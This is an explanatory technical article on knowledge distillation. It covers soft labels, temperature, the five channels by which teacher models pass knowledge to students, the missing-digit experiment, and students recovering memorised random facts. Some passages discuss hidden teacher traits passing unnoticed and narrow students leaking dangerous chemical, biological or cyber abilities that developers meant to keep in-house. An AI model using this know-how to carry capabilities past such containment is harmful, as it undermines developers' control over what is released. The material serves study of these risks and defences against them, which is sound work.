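# Off-task knowledge that passes from teacher models to students in distillation

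## What distillation is and what counts as off-task knowledge

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers mostly use it to save money. A very large model, or a group of models with averaged predictions, may give excellent answers but run too slowly for everyday use. A small student can keep much of the quality at a fraction of the cost. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the method its name and standard form, developing an earlier idea of Rich Caruana and his collaborators. Distillation is now an ordinary step in building large language models, the programs that write text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) lists DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3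 among the model families whose developers rely on it.

A student model may learn more from its teacher than its developer intended. For example, a model distilled to summarise news might also learn some of its teacher's knowledge of chemistry. Whether this happens, and to what extent, depends first on exactly what the student is trained to imitate.

### Soft labels and temperature

A classifier produces one raw score, called a logit, for each class it can choose. A function called softmax turns the logits v into probabilities p:

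pᵢ = exp(vᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, which normally equals 1. Higher values make the distribution flatter. The full set of probabilities is called the soft label, while a hard label records only the correct class.

A teacher model that must classify a photograph of a BMW as a BMW, a garbage truck or a carrot might give those classes logits of 8, 3 and −1. The classes come from Hinton and colleagues, but the logits are invented.

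| | BMW | Garbage truck | Carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Soft label, T = 1 | 0.9932 | 0.0067 | 0.0001 |
| Soft label, T = 4 | 0.718 | 0.206 | 0.076 |

A student can learn from the hard label that the picture shows a BMW. The soft label also shows that the teacher gives "garbage truck" about 55 times the probability of "carrot". The teacher wasn't trained to rank wrong answers, but learns to do so as a by-product of learning the right ones. The ranking differs between pictures with the same hard label. For example, one handwritten 2 may look slightly like a 3 to the teacher, and another slightly like a 7.

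At T = 1 this extra information hardly affects training, because the numbers that carry it are so small. That is why Hinton and colleagues raised the temperature, for teacher and student alike, during distillation. Write q for the student's probabilities and z for its logits. The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

L = T² × (−Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ) + λ × (−log q of the correct class, at T = 1)

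The first term, a cross-entropy, is smallest when the student's distribution equals the teacher's. The second term is ordinary training on hard labels, with a low weight λ, and developers drop it when they have no correct labels. The factor T² is included because the push from the soft labels would otherwise shrink as the temperature rises. With it, the first term pushes each student logit by T × (qᵢ − pᵢ). Suppose a student ranks the wrong answers in reverse order, with a logit of −1 for the truck and 3 for the carrot. The push on its truck logit is 0.0066 at T = 1 and 0.52 at T = 4, about eighty times stronger.

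At very high temperatures, the loss reduces to the squared difference between the two models' logits, after each set is shifted to average zero. The student is then trained to match the teacher's logit for every output, even very improbable ones. Very negative logits may be mostly noise, however, because ordinary training barely constrains them. Hinton and colleagues found that intermediate temperatures worked best when the student was much too small to absorb everything the teacher knew.

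For a language model, the classes are the tokens in its vocabulary, and the teacher supplies a soft label at every position in a text. Minimising this cross-entropy is equivalent to minimising the forward KL divergence, as *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) points out. The forward KL divergence measures the gap between two distributions, weighting each token by the teacher's probability. The reverse KL divergence weights each token by the student's probability instead, and the choice between them changes what the student learns.

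The transfer set is the set of inputs on which the student learns to imitate the teacher. It can be the teacher's own training data, but it need not resemble that data. In *Effectiveness of Arbitrary Transfer Sets for Data-free Knowledge Distillation*, Nayak, Mopuri and Chakraborty (2020) distilled a handwritten-digit classifier using images of random noise. The student reached 82% accuracy on real digits, and 93% when they chose noise images that the teacher classified evenly across the ten digits. On small colour photographs, unselected noise gave only 14%, barely better than guessing among ten classes. So a student can learn a subject from a transfer set with no visible connection to it, though not reliably.

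### Five channels from teacher to student

Developers distil language models in several ways, which differ in how much of the teacher's distribution reaches the student at each token.

Logit matching exposes the student to the most information from the teacher. The student processes a fixed text, and the loss compares the student's whole distribution over next tokens with the teacher's at every position. This requires the teacher's output scores, which outside customers of a commercial model rarely get.

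In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher's probabilities correct it token by token. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 among the models that use it. The full version compares the two models' whole distributions, but a common shortcut keeps one number per token: the log of the teacher's probability for the token the student wrote, minus the log of the student's own. Training reinforces the token if this number is positive and suppresses it if it is negative. Song and Zheng explain that suppressing a bad token does not identify a better one, so the student gets little direct correction toward continuations that the teacher favours but the student almost never writes.

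However, the number of prompts is a poor guide to how much a student has had the chance to learn, because its own attempts at even one problem can vary widely. Fu and colleagues trained a student on a single maths problem, with 64 attempts per update, and after 300 steps it had closed 69% of the gap with its teacher on three maths benchmarks. They also grouped the partial texts at which the teacher gives guidance into 200 clusters. Attempts at one problem reached 71.5% of the clusters reached by a run on about 17,000 problems.

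Sequence distillation removes the probabilities. The teacher writes answers, and the student trains on them as it would on human text, so each token acts as a hard label. The teacher's ranking of wrong answers shows up only in how often each one is sampled. At T = 1, the BMW teacher would answer "garbage truck" about once in 150 samples and "carrot" about once in 8,000. With one sample per picture, the answer would almost always be "BMW".

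The teacher can also write out an explanation before each answer. The tokens are still hard labels, but they now include intermediate steps and facts that a bare answer leaves out. Developers can choose how much of this text to train the student on. For example, in *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities*, Chaganti (2026) used a teacher that reasons at length before it answers, but trained the student only on the final answers.

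Finally, the teacher can write a large synthetic corpus of training text, such as textbooks, exercises or dialogues, and the developer can train a student on all of it, sometimes from random weights. This reveals no more per token than sequence distillation does. But it can cover a wider range of subjects than any other channel, so the amount revealed per token is not enough to rank the channels by risk.

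### What counts as off-task

Off-task knowledge is any ability, fact or disposition of the teacher that the student's assigned task does not require. For a news summariser, that could mean organic chemistry, the memorised answers to an exam, or a habit of refusing certain requests. In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) studied image models, asking whether students learn to locate objects in the same way as their teachers and are fooled by the same doctored images. They found that existing methods can pass on such properties indirectly, as well as improving the student's performance on the task.

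A good score on the assigned task doesn't show whether a student has gained or lost anything else, because training constrains only the outputs it compares, on the inputs in the transfer set. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, therefore warns that a student may match its teacher's score and still have lost, for example, its sense of when not to answer. The same reasoning applies to unnoticed gains. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), students picked up a preference of their teacher from its worked maths solutions, while their maths accuracy stayed within one percentage point of a matched control without the trait.

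It isn't always clear what counts as off-task, because some knowledge is unnecessary for doing a task but very useful for learning it. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) trained small networks to work out whether a set of 16 bits contained an odd number of ones. When the training data also included the same problem on each of four groups of four bits, 27 of 40 networks learned the 16-bit version, compared with none of 40 without the easier problems. The researchers stress that the task is contrived, but a developer who removes everything that looks off-task may also prevent the student from learning the task itself.

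The amount of off-task knowledge that leaks matters to a developer who keeps a powerful general model in-house and releases only narrow students, because that plan relies on the students being narrow. Michaud and colleagues suggest that narrow systems may have fewer dangerous capabilities, including those relevant to chemical and biological weapons. Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* proposes generating distillation data that avoids unwanted knowledge, but says it is unclear how much a student would still infer from imitation. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, then its most powerful model, and generally released the less capable Claude Opus 4.7. It had experimented with ways to limit Opus 4.7's cyber abilities during training, though it did not present the model as a distilled student. Keeping the general model in-house probably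 still works if narrow students recover 2% of its dangerous abilities, but at 40% the developer has published a weak copy of the model it meant to keep, and it cannot recall weights that other people have already downloaded.

### Where the knowledge came from

Suppose the news summariser can answer chemistry questions. It may have been able to do so before distillation, or it may have generalised from the task, since practice at reading closely helps with exam questions on most subjects. The third possibility is that the teacher passed on its knowledge of chemistry, and only knowledge acquired this way counts as leakage.

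A raw model often performs well below what it can do, so its prior ability is easy to underestimate. In Chaganti's experiment, the distilled student beat the untrained model, held to the right output format, by 16.8 points on summary quality. That lead fell to 4.9 points when the untrained model's prompt included two or three worked examples, so a better prompt closed about 12 points of the 17-point gap.

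Sampling the student many times before distillation shows more precisely what it can already do. *Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers* (2026) separates problems that the student never solved from problems that it solved sometimes, but less often than the teacher. A student with 4 billion parameters never solved 152 problems and solved 402 others less often than the teacher, so over 70% of the teacher's lead was on problems the student could already sometimes solve. Even repeated failure does not prove that the student lacks an ability. A relearning test can reveal a hidden ability by training the student further and measuring how quickly the ability returns.

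Generalisation is harder to rule out. The same work trained some students without a teacher, using reinforcement learning (training by reward). The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, improved on 41.0% of the problems it had never solved. Two versions distilled from a teacher improved on 41.6% and 50.7%. These problems were on-task, but a new off-task ability that appears during distillation may likewise owe little or nothing to the teacher.

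The best remedy is a clean-teacher control, a second student distilled in the same way from a teacher that lacks the knowledge under test. Both students start from the same weights and train on the same kind of material, so prior ability and generalisation should raise their scores equally. The difference between their scores estimates how much of the tested knowledge leaked from the first teacher. The estimate is less reliable if the teachers differ in anything besides that knowledge.

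### The share of the gap recovered

Raw gains are hard to compare across experiments, since some teachers are far ahead of their students and others only slightly. A ratio puts them on one scale:

share of the gap recovered = (student after − student before) / (teacher − student before)

Suppose a student scores 20 before distillation and 30 after it, and its teacher scores 60. The student has gained 10 of a possible 40 points, or 25%. If a student of a clean teacher reaches 26, then 6 of those 10 points would have come anyway, and only 4 of the 40, or 10%, can be credited to the teacher's special knowledge.

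Corrections of this size occur in real experiments. Mansurov and colleagues trained a teacher on questions from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, then trained a small Qwen3 model on number sequences the teacher wrote. The student's GPQA score rose from 26.26% to 29.80%, closing 12% of the gap to the teacher's 56.57%. A student of a clean teacher reached 28.28%. The difference between the two students is 1.52 points, or 5% of the gap, which is three answers on the 198-question test.

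That student and teacher were a cross-origin pair, meaning they were built from different base models of the same family. In a same-origin pair, both come from one base model. The distinction matters because, according to Mansurov and colleagues, earlier work found that number sequences passed traits from teacher to student only when the two shared a base model.

The ratio goes by several names. Fu and colleagues call it the gap recovery ratio, where 100% means the student has matched its teacher and anything higher means it has done better. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) credits a closely related measure, the performance gap recovered, to Burns and colleagues (2023), who applied it to strong models learning from weak supervisors. Hinton and colleagues had already used this kind of measure in 2015, when they reported that their distilled speech recogniser kept more than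 80% of the accuracy improvement achieved by an ensemble of ten models.

The ratio fails when the teacher is hardly better than the student. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) treats it as well defined only when the teacher scores higher, and Chaganti warns that it becomes unstable when the two scores are close. In Mansurov and colleagues' results on ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, the Gemma-4B student scored 89.42% before distillation and its teacher scored 88.57%. One distilled version scored 90.19%, and the formula turns this small improvement into minus 91%. Chaganti therefore gives the change in percentage points next to every ratio.

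## A classifier that recognised a digit it was never shown

In 2015 Hinton and colleagues gave an early demonstration that a student can learn things that are not in its transfer set. They trained a student on handwritten digits with no 3s among them, and it then recognised nearly every 3 in the test. The student had only about 1.3 million weights, compared with 0.6 billion in the smallest language model mentioned so far. The experiment is now mostly of historical interest, but networks this small make it easy to follow how the knowledge passed from teacher to student.

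### The missing 3

The images came from MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of the digits 0 to 9. The teacher had two hidden layers of 1,200 units each and trained on all the training images, shifted at random by up to two pixels. It made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network, with 800 units per layer and ordinary training, made 146. When the smaller network also had to match the teacher's soft labels at a temperature of 20, it made 74 errors, closing 91% of the gap. The smaller network's training images were never shifted, so Hinton and colleagues concluded that the soft labels had also passed on what the teacher learned from shifted images.

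They then removed every 3 from the transfer set and trained the student again.

| Student | Errors on all 10,000 test images | Errors on the 1,010 3s | Errors on other digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all ten digits | 74 | not reported | not reported |
| Trained without 3s | 206 | 133 | 73 |
| Trained without 3s, bias for 3 raised by 3.5 | 109 | 14 | 95 |

Even before any correction, the student recognised 877 of the 1,010 test images of a 3, or 87%. Most of its errors occurred because its bias for "3" was much too low for a test in which one image in ten is a 3. A class's bias is a constant that the network adds to that class's logit whatever the image shows. Training adjusts the bias until the student's average probability for the class matches the average in its targets. The transfer set contained no 3s, so the average target for "3" was very low, and training lowered the bias to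 match.

Hinton and colleagues raised the bias for "3" by 3.5, which multiplies the odds of "3" against any other digit by about 33. The student then recognised 98.6% of the 3s but made 22 more errors on other digits. The researchers chose 3.5 because it gave the best result on the test set, so the 98.6% is slightly optimistic. But the increase is one number, the same for every image, so it can't contain information about what a 3 looks like. That information must have come from the teacher, because the student had no earlier training and no image labelled 3.

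In a second, more extreme run, the transfer set contained only 7s and 8s, which make up about a fifth of the test set. The student got 47.3% of the test images wrong, far fewer than the roughly 80% it would have missed if it could recognise only those two digits. Its biases for 7 and 8 were too high, and lowering both by 7.6 cut the error rate to 13.2%. Hinton and colleagues again tuned the correction on the test set.

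### How other digits teach the shape of a 3

The student's logit for "3" is a weighted sum of the features that its last hidden layer detects, plus the bias. A feature might be a curve at the top of the image or a closed loop on the left. Training on images of other digits can set these weights correctly, as long as the teacher's probability for "3" varies from image to image.

Of the two handwritten 2s from earlier, the first looks slightly like a 3 and the second slightly like a 7. In Hinton and colleagues' example, the teacher gives the first a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7, and these probabilities are swapped for the second. If the teacher also gives each of the other seven digits 10⁻⁹, then at T = 20 the first image's soft label has 11.5% on "3" and 8.2% on "7", and the second's has 8.2% on "3" and 11.5% on "7". To match both, the student has to produce a higher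 logit for "3" on the first image than on the second. Training therefore strengthens the weights on features that separate the two images, perhaps the rounded top of the first 2.

Other digits supply other parts of the shape. Many 5s have the same lower curve as a 3. An 8 has both of the right-hand curves, but also strokes on the left that close them into loops. After thousands of such images, the weights favour the two curves and count against the closed loops. A real 3 has both curves and no loops, so its weighted sum can come out higher than that of any image in the transfer set. (The strokes are illustrative, since Hinton and colleagues didn't examine which features their student used.)

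Ojha and colleagues give a mathematical version for a very simple classifier. Suppose the teacher's score for an image x is

z = w · x + b

where w contains one weight per pixel and b is the bias. A hard label shows only whether z is above or below zero, and many different values of w and b would satisfy that condition for every training image. The score itself gives one exact equation per image. With m pixels there are m + 1 unknowns, so m + 1 sufficiently varied images determine w and b completely. For MNIST's 784 pixels that would be 785 images, and nothing in the argument requires any of them to be a 3. The student would then agree with the teacher on every possible image. Real networks are not linear, so their students recover the teacher's function only approximately.

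A teacher's ranking of wrong answers is popularly called "dark knowledge", after the 2014 lecture *Dark knowledge* by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean. In one example from the slides, a higher temperature raises the probability of "cow" for a picture of a dog from one in a million to 0.05, and that of "car" from one in a billion to 0.005.

Hinton and colleagues withheld the images of 3s from the student, but not all information about the digit. The student's output layer still had a slot for "3", and the teacher supplied a target for that slot on every image of another digit. Without the slot, the student could not have answered "3". A language model has an output for every token in its vocabulary, whatever its task, so developers who distil one on a narrow topic normally leave the slots for other topics in place. Knowledge of chemistry, however, involves much more than one output. A 3 is also easy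 to infer because it shares strokes with other digits, whereas a fact that resembles no other, such as a randomly assigned label, offers no such clues.

Colour photographs gave much weaker results. Nayak and colleagues distilled a classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles. They used about 10,000 images from only some of the classes and tested every student on all ten.

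| Classes in the transfer set | Student's accuracy | Highest possible score on those classes alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19.56% | 20% |
| 4 | 34.50% | 40% |
| 6 | 46.08% | 60% |
| 8 | 58.94% | 80% |
| 10 | 71.24% | 100% |

No student with missing classes scored higher than it could have by recognising only the classes it was shown, so these figures give no sign that any student recognised the missing ones. However, Nayak and colleagues did not report correcting the biases, so some knowledge of the missing classes may have gone unnoticed.

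### How far the images can stray from the task

The transfer set for the omitted digit still consisted of handwritten digits, but later researchers replaced the images altogether. Menghani and Ravi (2019), in *Learning from a Teacher using Unlabeled Data*, trained students only on images from a different collection, with the teacher's outputs as the only targets. In their example, a student might learn something about huskies from a picture of an Arctic wolf if the teacher gives "husky" a higher probability than other breeds. Nayak and colleagues used images further from the task, including house numbers and celebrity faces. Asano and Saeed (2021), in *The Augmented Image Prior*, used a single picture, which they cropped, rotated and recoloured to produce tens of thousands of training patches.

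| Teacher's subject | Images in the transfer set | Student | Teacher | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Clothing | 96.2% | 99.5% | Menghani and Ravi |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | Photographs from 100 other classes | 79.5% | 84.7% | Menghani and Ravi |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers and celebrity faces | 75.9% | 83.0% | Nayak and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | Patches of one picture | 94.1% | 95.4% | Asano and Saeed |
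| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Patches of one picture | 73.8% | 78.1% | Asano and Saeed |
| Caltech-256 (256 classes) | OpenImages, about 9 million varied photographs | 64.0% | 68.2% | Menghani and Ravi |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | OpenImages | 55.6% and 59.5% in two runs | 72.0% | Menghani and Ravi |
| ImageNet | Patches of one picture | 69.0% | 69.5% | Asano and Saeed |

Some of these rows are better evidence than others. OpenImages covers about 20,000 classes, so it very likely contains many of the objects that the students later had to recognise. Menghani and Ravi's paper is also an unfinished draft, with placeholders in place of some results. The clothing result is more striking, because no item of clothing is a digit, but it depended heavily on the design of the networks. The teacher and student were both convolutional networks, which scan an image for local patterns. When the student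 was instead a small non-convolutional network, its accuracy fell to 68.6%.

In *Knowledge distillation*, Beyer, Zhai and colleagues (2021) offer a general explanation for why unrelated images work. They treat the teacher as a function from images to probabilities, and distillation as fitting the student to that function at as many points as possible. An image is useful if the teacher's output on it reveals something about the function, whether or not the image makes sense. They tested this by distilling a pet-breed classifier using only photographs of food. The student identified the breed of about 30% of real pets correctly, compared with under 3% for guessing among the 37 breeds. This was still far worse than training on pet photographs. ImageNet photographs, which overlap in content with the pet photographs, did almost as well as the real ones if training lasted long enough.

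A student can learn nothing if the images are badly chosen. When Asano and Saeed replaced their picture with random noise, the ImageNet student stayed at 0.1% accuracy, the same as guessing. On CIFAR-100, the student reached 19.5% with noise, 39.7% with a picture of outer space and 66.1% with a busy picture of animals. Varied images work better partly because they produce varied answers from the teacher. Balancing across classes, which helped Nayak and colleagues with noise images, also helped with photographs. On CIFAR-10, it raised a student trained on house numbers from 40.5% to 64.9%, though it also meant adding more varied photographs. Distorting the images during training, for example by rotating them, raised accuracy further to 79.2%. *What Makes a Good Dataset for Knowledge Distillation?* (2024) reports successful distillation even with unnatural synthetic images.

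Asano and Saeed also measured how much of this depends on dark knowledge. They gave some students only the teacher's top answer for each patch, without probabilities. Accuracy fell only from 93.3% to 91.9% on CIFAR-10, but from 68.7% to 60.8% on CIFAR-100 and from 69.0% to 43.8% on ImageNet. So bare labels carried most of the knowledge with ten classes, and much less with a thousand. Bare labels work because the teacher sorts the patches into many different classes, even though the picture contains almost none of the objects those classes name. The student in the omitted-digit experiment could hardly have learned this way, because the teacher's top answer for an image of another digit is almost never "3".

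### Properties other than accuracy

A student can also inherit behaviour that its score doesn't measure. Ojha and colleagues trained an ImageNet teacher on photographs with randomly altered brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, so that it learned to ignore colour changes. They trained the students only on photographs with normal colours. They then recoloured 50,000 test photographs and measured how often each model's answer stayed the same. The teacher's answer stayed the same for 92.5% of the photographs, compared with 71.3% for a student trained without a teacher. The distilled student reached 82.1%, closing about half of the gap.

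Ojha and colleagues ran two controls. In the first, they distilled another student from a teacher without the colour training, and that student's agreement score was considerably lower. The second tested whether soft labels from any source have this effect. To make soft labels without a teacher, the researchers took the correct label for each photograph, added random noise and softened the result into a probability distribution. A student trained on these labels reached 70.49% accuracy on ordinary photographs, against 70.04% for the student trained without a teacher and 71.10% for the one distilled from the colour-trained teacher. On the separate test of resistance to colour changes, the artificial labels helped only marginally. Together, the controls are good evidence that the resistance came from the colour-trained teacher.

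Weaknesses also passed from teacher to student. The researchers altered photographs very slightly to fool the teacher, then tested them on the students. The altered photographs fooled students trained alone 44.2% of the time and distilled students 48% to 52% of the time. Photographs designed to fool an unrelated network did not produce this difference. The effect is small and rests on only two training runs per setting, so it deserves less weight than the colour result. However, it also appeared in students whose accuracy distillation had not improved, which suggests that off-task properties can pass to students even when distillation fails at its main purpose.

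In another experiment, the teacher classified faces by gender and was less accurate for one racial group than for the others. A student trained without a teacher on a more balanced set of faces performed roughly equally well across groups. Distillation on the same balanced set improved the student's overall accuracy, but less so for the group on which the teacher was weak, making the student less fair. Students also gained knowledge of kinds of images they had not seen. A teacher trained on four collections of photographs taught a student on three of them, and the student's accuracy on the fourth was 71.8%, compared with 54.3% for a student trained without a teacher.

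Inheritance was much weaker when the teacher and student had different designs. When the teacher was a transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the student was a convolutional network, the altered photographs fooled the distilled student no more often than the independent one. Resistance to colour changes did pass between a transformer and a convolutional network, but less strongly than between two convolutional networks.

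A teacher's behaviour can also fail to pass to the student because the transfer set never brings it out. *When Data-Free Knowledge Distillation Meets Non-Transferable Teacher* (2025) used a teacher deliberately trained to fail outside its own domain. The teacher scored 90.8% on CIFAR-10 but only 10.4%, about the level of guessing, on STL, another ten-class photograph dataset. A student distilled on CIFAR-10 images alone scored 58.1% on STL, so it did not pick up the failure. When the transfer set also included STL images, the student's STL score dropped to 10.5%. The colour training probably passed on more readily because it had changed how the teacher responded to ordinary photographs, whereas the training to fail had little effect on the teacher's outputs on CIFAR-10.

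## Recovering withheld random facts from soft labels

Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, trained teachers to memorise random labels, then distilled students on the teachers' soft labels for some of the examples. The students recovered part of the withheld labels, and in some settings all of them. Unlike images of a handwritten 3, examples given the same random label have no shared features from which a student could work out that label.

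In most of these experiments, each fact pairs a list of random numbers with a randomly drawn class. The teacher memorises n facts. The student trains on the teacher's soft labels for a fraction ρ of them and is then tested on the rest. The classes are independent of one another, so there is no rule to learn. A student that learned its own facts perfectly from hard labels alone would have to guess the withheld ones, and with c classes it would be right one time in c. Any higher score means that the soft labels contained information about the withheld facts. The student can't have known these facts beforehand, because the researchers generated them for the experiment.

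In one small demonstration, each fact was a point on a plane paired with one of three classes, and the teacher was a network with 100 hidden units. Students trained on 60% of the points. With hard labels they classified about 30% of the withheld points correctly, no better than guessing, and with soft labels about 50%. With 20 classes and a larger network, they got about 6% right with hard labels and 66% with soft labels.

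### Counting equations in a linear classifier

A linear classifier with two classes is simple enough to show exactly when recovery succeeds. The input x is a list of d numbers, and the teacher has one weight for each:

z = w · x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

The teacher answers with one class if z is positive and with the other if z is negative.

A teacher with d weights can memorise only a limited number of random facts, and Thomas Cover worked out the limit in 1965. There are 2ⁿ ways to assign two classes to n random inputs. The share that a linear classifier can reproduce equals the probability of getting at most d − 1 heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. For d = 1,000, this probability is practically 1 at n = 1,500, exactly one half at n = 2,000, and about one in 100,000 at n = 2,200. So for large d, the teacher can memorise everything up to about n/d = 2 and fails soon after.

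The student's side is a matter of counting equations. Suppose the soft label gives the first class a probability p at temperature T. Inverting the softmax function gives the teacher's logit:

z = T × log(p / (1 − p))

Each fact shown to the student therefore supplies one exact equation, w · x = z, as each image did for the linear digit classifier in the previous section. Here d varied inputs are enough to determine the teacher's d weights, because there is no bias to find. The student sees ρn facts, so it can recover the teacher completely when

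ρn ≥ d, or equivalently n/d ≥ 1/ρ

Behrens and Zdeborová call this the identifiability threshold. A student above this threshold has the teacher's weights, so it gives the teacher's answer to every input, including the withheld facts.

Suppose a teacher with 1,000 weights has memorised 1,500 facts. A student trained on the teacher's soft labels for 80% of them has 1,200 equations for 1,000 unknowns, and recovers all 300 withheld facts. A student trained on 60% has only 900 equations, which infinitely many sets of weights satisfy. The usual method picks the set with the smallest norm. These weights match the teacher's in the 900 directions that the equations cover and are zero in the other 100, so the student only partly recovers the 600 withheld facts.

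The teacher's soft labels for 1,200 facts can reveal 300 unrelated ones because the teacher stores all 1,500 in the same 1,000 weights. Learning any one fact slightly changes the teacher's logits for the rest. These changes appear in the soft labels but not in the hard labels, because they don't alter which class has the highest logit.

The predicted thresholds fit the experiments closely. With d = 1,600, teachers memorised everything up to an n/d of about 1.96, compared with a theoretical limit of 2. Students shown 80% of the facts reached 99% accuracy on the withheld ones at an n/d of about 1.26, compared with a prediction of 1.25.

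Together, the two limits imply that a student in this setting must see at least half the facts to recover all the others. With less than half, it would need a teacher trained on more than 2d facts, and that teacher would have got some of them wrong. The required fraction falls as the number of classes, c, grows. In runs with up to 50 classes, the number of facts the teacher could memorise rose roughly in proportion to c / log c, while the number needed to identify the teacher hardly changed. So with many classes, a small sample of the teacher's facts might be enough to recover the rest.

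### Transformers, ReLU networks and GPT-2

Real teachers learn rules as well as isolated facts, so Behrens and Zdeborová also tested a task with a rule, in which the model adds two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after dividing by 113. The teacher was a one-layer transformer trained on 3,830 of the 12,769 possible problems. Networks trained this way memorise their problems first and learn the rule much later. The researchers stopped training one teacher when it had done little more than memorise, another slightly later, and a third after it had fully learned the rule.

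They then tested the students on problems that the teacher had memorised but the student had not seen, and on problems that neither had seen. At T = 10, students of the first teacher did better on the memorised problems, which shows that they were recovering what the teacher had memorised and not just learning arithmetic. When the students saw enough of the teacher's problems, they got every withheld one right. On new problems, they scored as poorly as the teacher even after training five times as long, so they had not learned the rule either.

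At T = 0.1, the choice of teacher made no difference. Students eventually found the rule by themselves if they had enough training problems, and otherwise failed on new ones. At T = 10, students of the teacher that had learned the rule picked it up almost at once and from fewer problems. So the high temperature made students copy whatever function the teacher had learned, good or bad.

Networks with a hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, behaved less smoothly than linear classifiers. These networks had 500 hidden units, inputs of 1,000 random numbers and 100 classes. When the teacher had memorised 25,000 facts, the student learned the facts it was shown perfectly, and its accuracy on the withheld facts rose steadily with the fraction shown. When the teacher had memorised 100,000 facts, the student at first began to fail even on the facts it was shown, but once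 that fraction was large enough, its accuracy on both shown and withheld facts jumped to 100%.

Behrens and Zdeborová concluded that the student can end up either memorising the soft labels it has seen, which leaks some information about the ones it hasn't, or reproducing the teacher's function, which leaks everything. To tell these outcomes apart, they gave some students shuffled soft labels, each taken from a different fact with the same class. The top answer was still correct, but the smaller probabilities no longer matched the input. Just before the jump, the normal student's accuracy on its own facts was close to that of a student with shuffled labels, as if it too had been memorising labels one by one.

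The number of equations is a much poorer guide to recovery here than in the linear case. With 65% of 100,000 facts and 100 classes, the student had to match 6.5 million probabilities with about 550,000 weights. Even so, it spent part of its training in the memorising state before it jumped to the teacher's function. Gradual training may take a long time to find that function, or miss it, even when the data is enough to determine it.

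The experiment closest to a modern language model used GPT-2, from 2019. Each of the 6,000 facts paired a sequence of three random numbers between 1 and 1,000 with one of 1,000 classes.

| Share of facts shown | Facts withheld | Accuracy on withheld facts | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4,800 | 21.3% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 3,000 | 52.4% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 1,200 | 65.2% | 0.1% |

These are large leaks, though no student recovered everything. The preprint has a placeholder where the teacher's accuracy should be, so readers can't calculate the exact share of the gap recovered. The teacher and student also both started as pre-trained GPT-2. That shared starting point may have helped, and the researchers didn't test pairs with different ones. Each number from 1 to 1,000 appears about 18 times in the 6,000 sequences, so the student usually saw the parts of a withheld sequence elsewhere. A fact about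 a person who never appears in the transfer set would probably be harder to recover.

The ICLR 2026 version of *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data* (Behrens and Zdeborová) links perfect recovery in linear classifiers and one-layer networks to the student copying the teacher's whole function. Partial recovery does not require a full copy. An earlier workshop paper, *Knowledge Distillation for Random Data* (Behrens, 2025), found that partial recovery also occurred when students matched the similarities between the teacher's internal representations instead of its logits.

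### Which parts of the soft label matter

Behrens and Zdeborová altered the soft labels to locate the information about withheld facts. They tested the 100-class ReLU networks at T = 20, with students that saw 70% of the facts.

First they removed every fact of one class from the student's transfer set, as Hinton and colleagues had done with the digit 3. The student still did well on withheld facts of that class. Then they restored those facts and set the class's probability to zero in the soft labels of all facts with other answers. Accuracy on the class collapsed, while the other classes were almost unaffected. So a student learns which inputs belong to a class mainly from the small probabilities that the teacher gives that class on inputs from other classes.

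The smallest probabilities also mattered. Students that would otherwise have recovered the teacher failed to do so when only the lowest of the 100 values in each label was set to zero, and zeroing 10 or 50 values made the results worse. One reason may be that a zero trains the student to make that logit as negative as possible, so every label in the transfer set contains a false equation for the student to fit.

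Developers often keep only the few largest probabilities anyway, because storing a value for every token takes a lot of space. Behrens and Zdeborová suggest that this may stop memorised facts from passing to the student. They also cite earlier work on natural photographs in which the top few probabilities were enough to bring a student close to its teacher. If both findings hold for large language models, truncating the labels would be a simple way to keep most of the useful knowledge and block much of the memorised kind. The evidence is too limited to rely on yet, since the truncation test covers only small networks and random data. Truncation also would not stop facts that the teacher writes out in full.

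Temperature works as a control for a similar reason. At T = 0.1, a gap of 5 between two logits becomes a gap of 50, and the runner-up's probability falls to about 2 × 10⁻²². The soft label is then effectively a hard label, and the traces of other facts disappear. Very high temperatures also destroy information because every label approaches the same uniform distribution, so leakage is greatest at intermediate temperatures.

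However, a low temperature limits only what ordinary training extracts. Someone who has the soft labels can undo the scaling by multiplying the log probabilities by T, as Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) point out in *Students Parrot Their Teachers*. Only rounding or deleting values removes the information permanently.

### Memorised passages in natural text

Experiments with random facts show what soft labels can carry in principle. Language models also memorise passages of their training text, sometimes including private information, and developers have hoped that students would not inherit these passages through distillation. Studies appear to contradict one another on whether they do.

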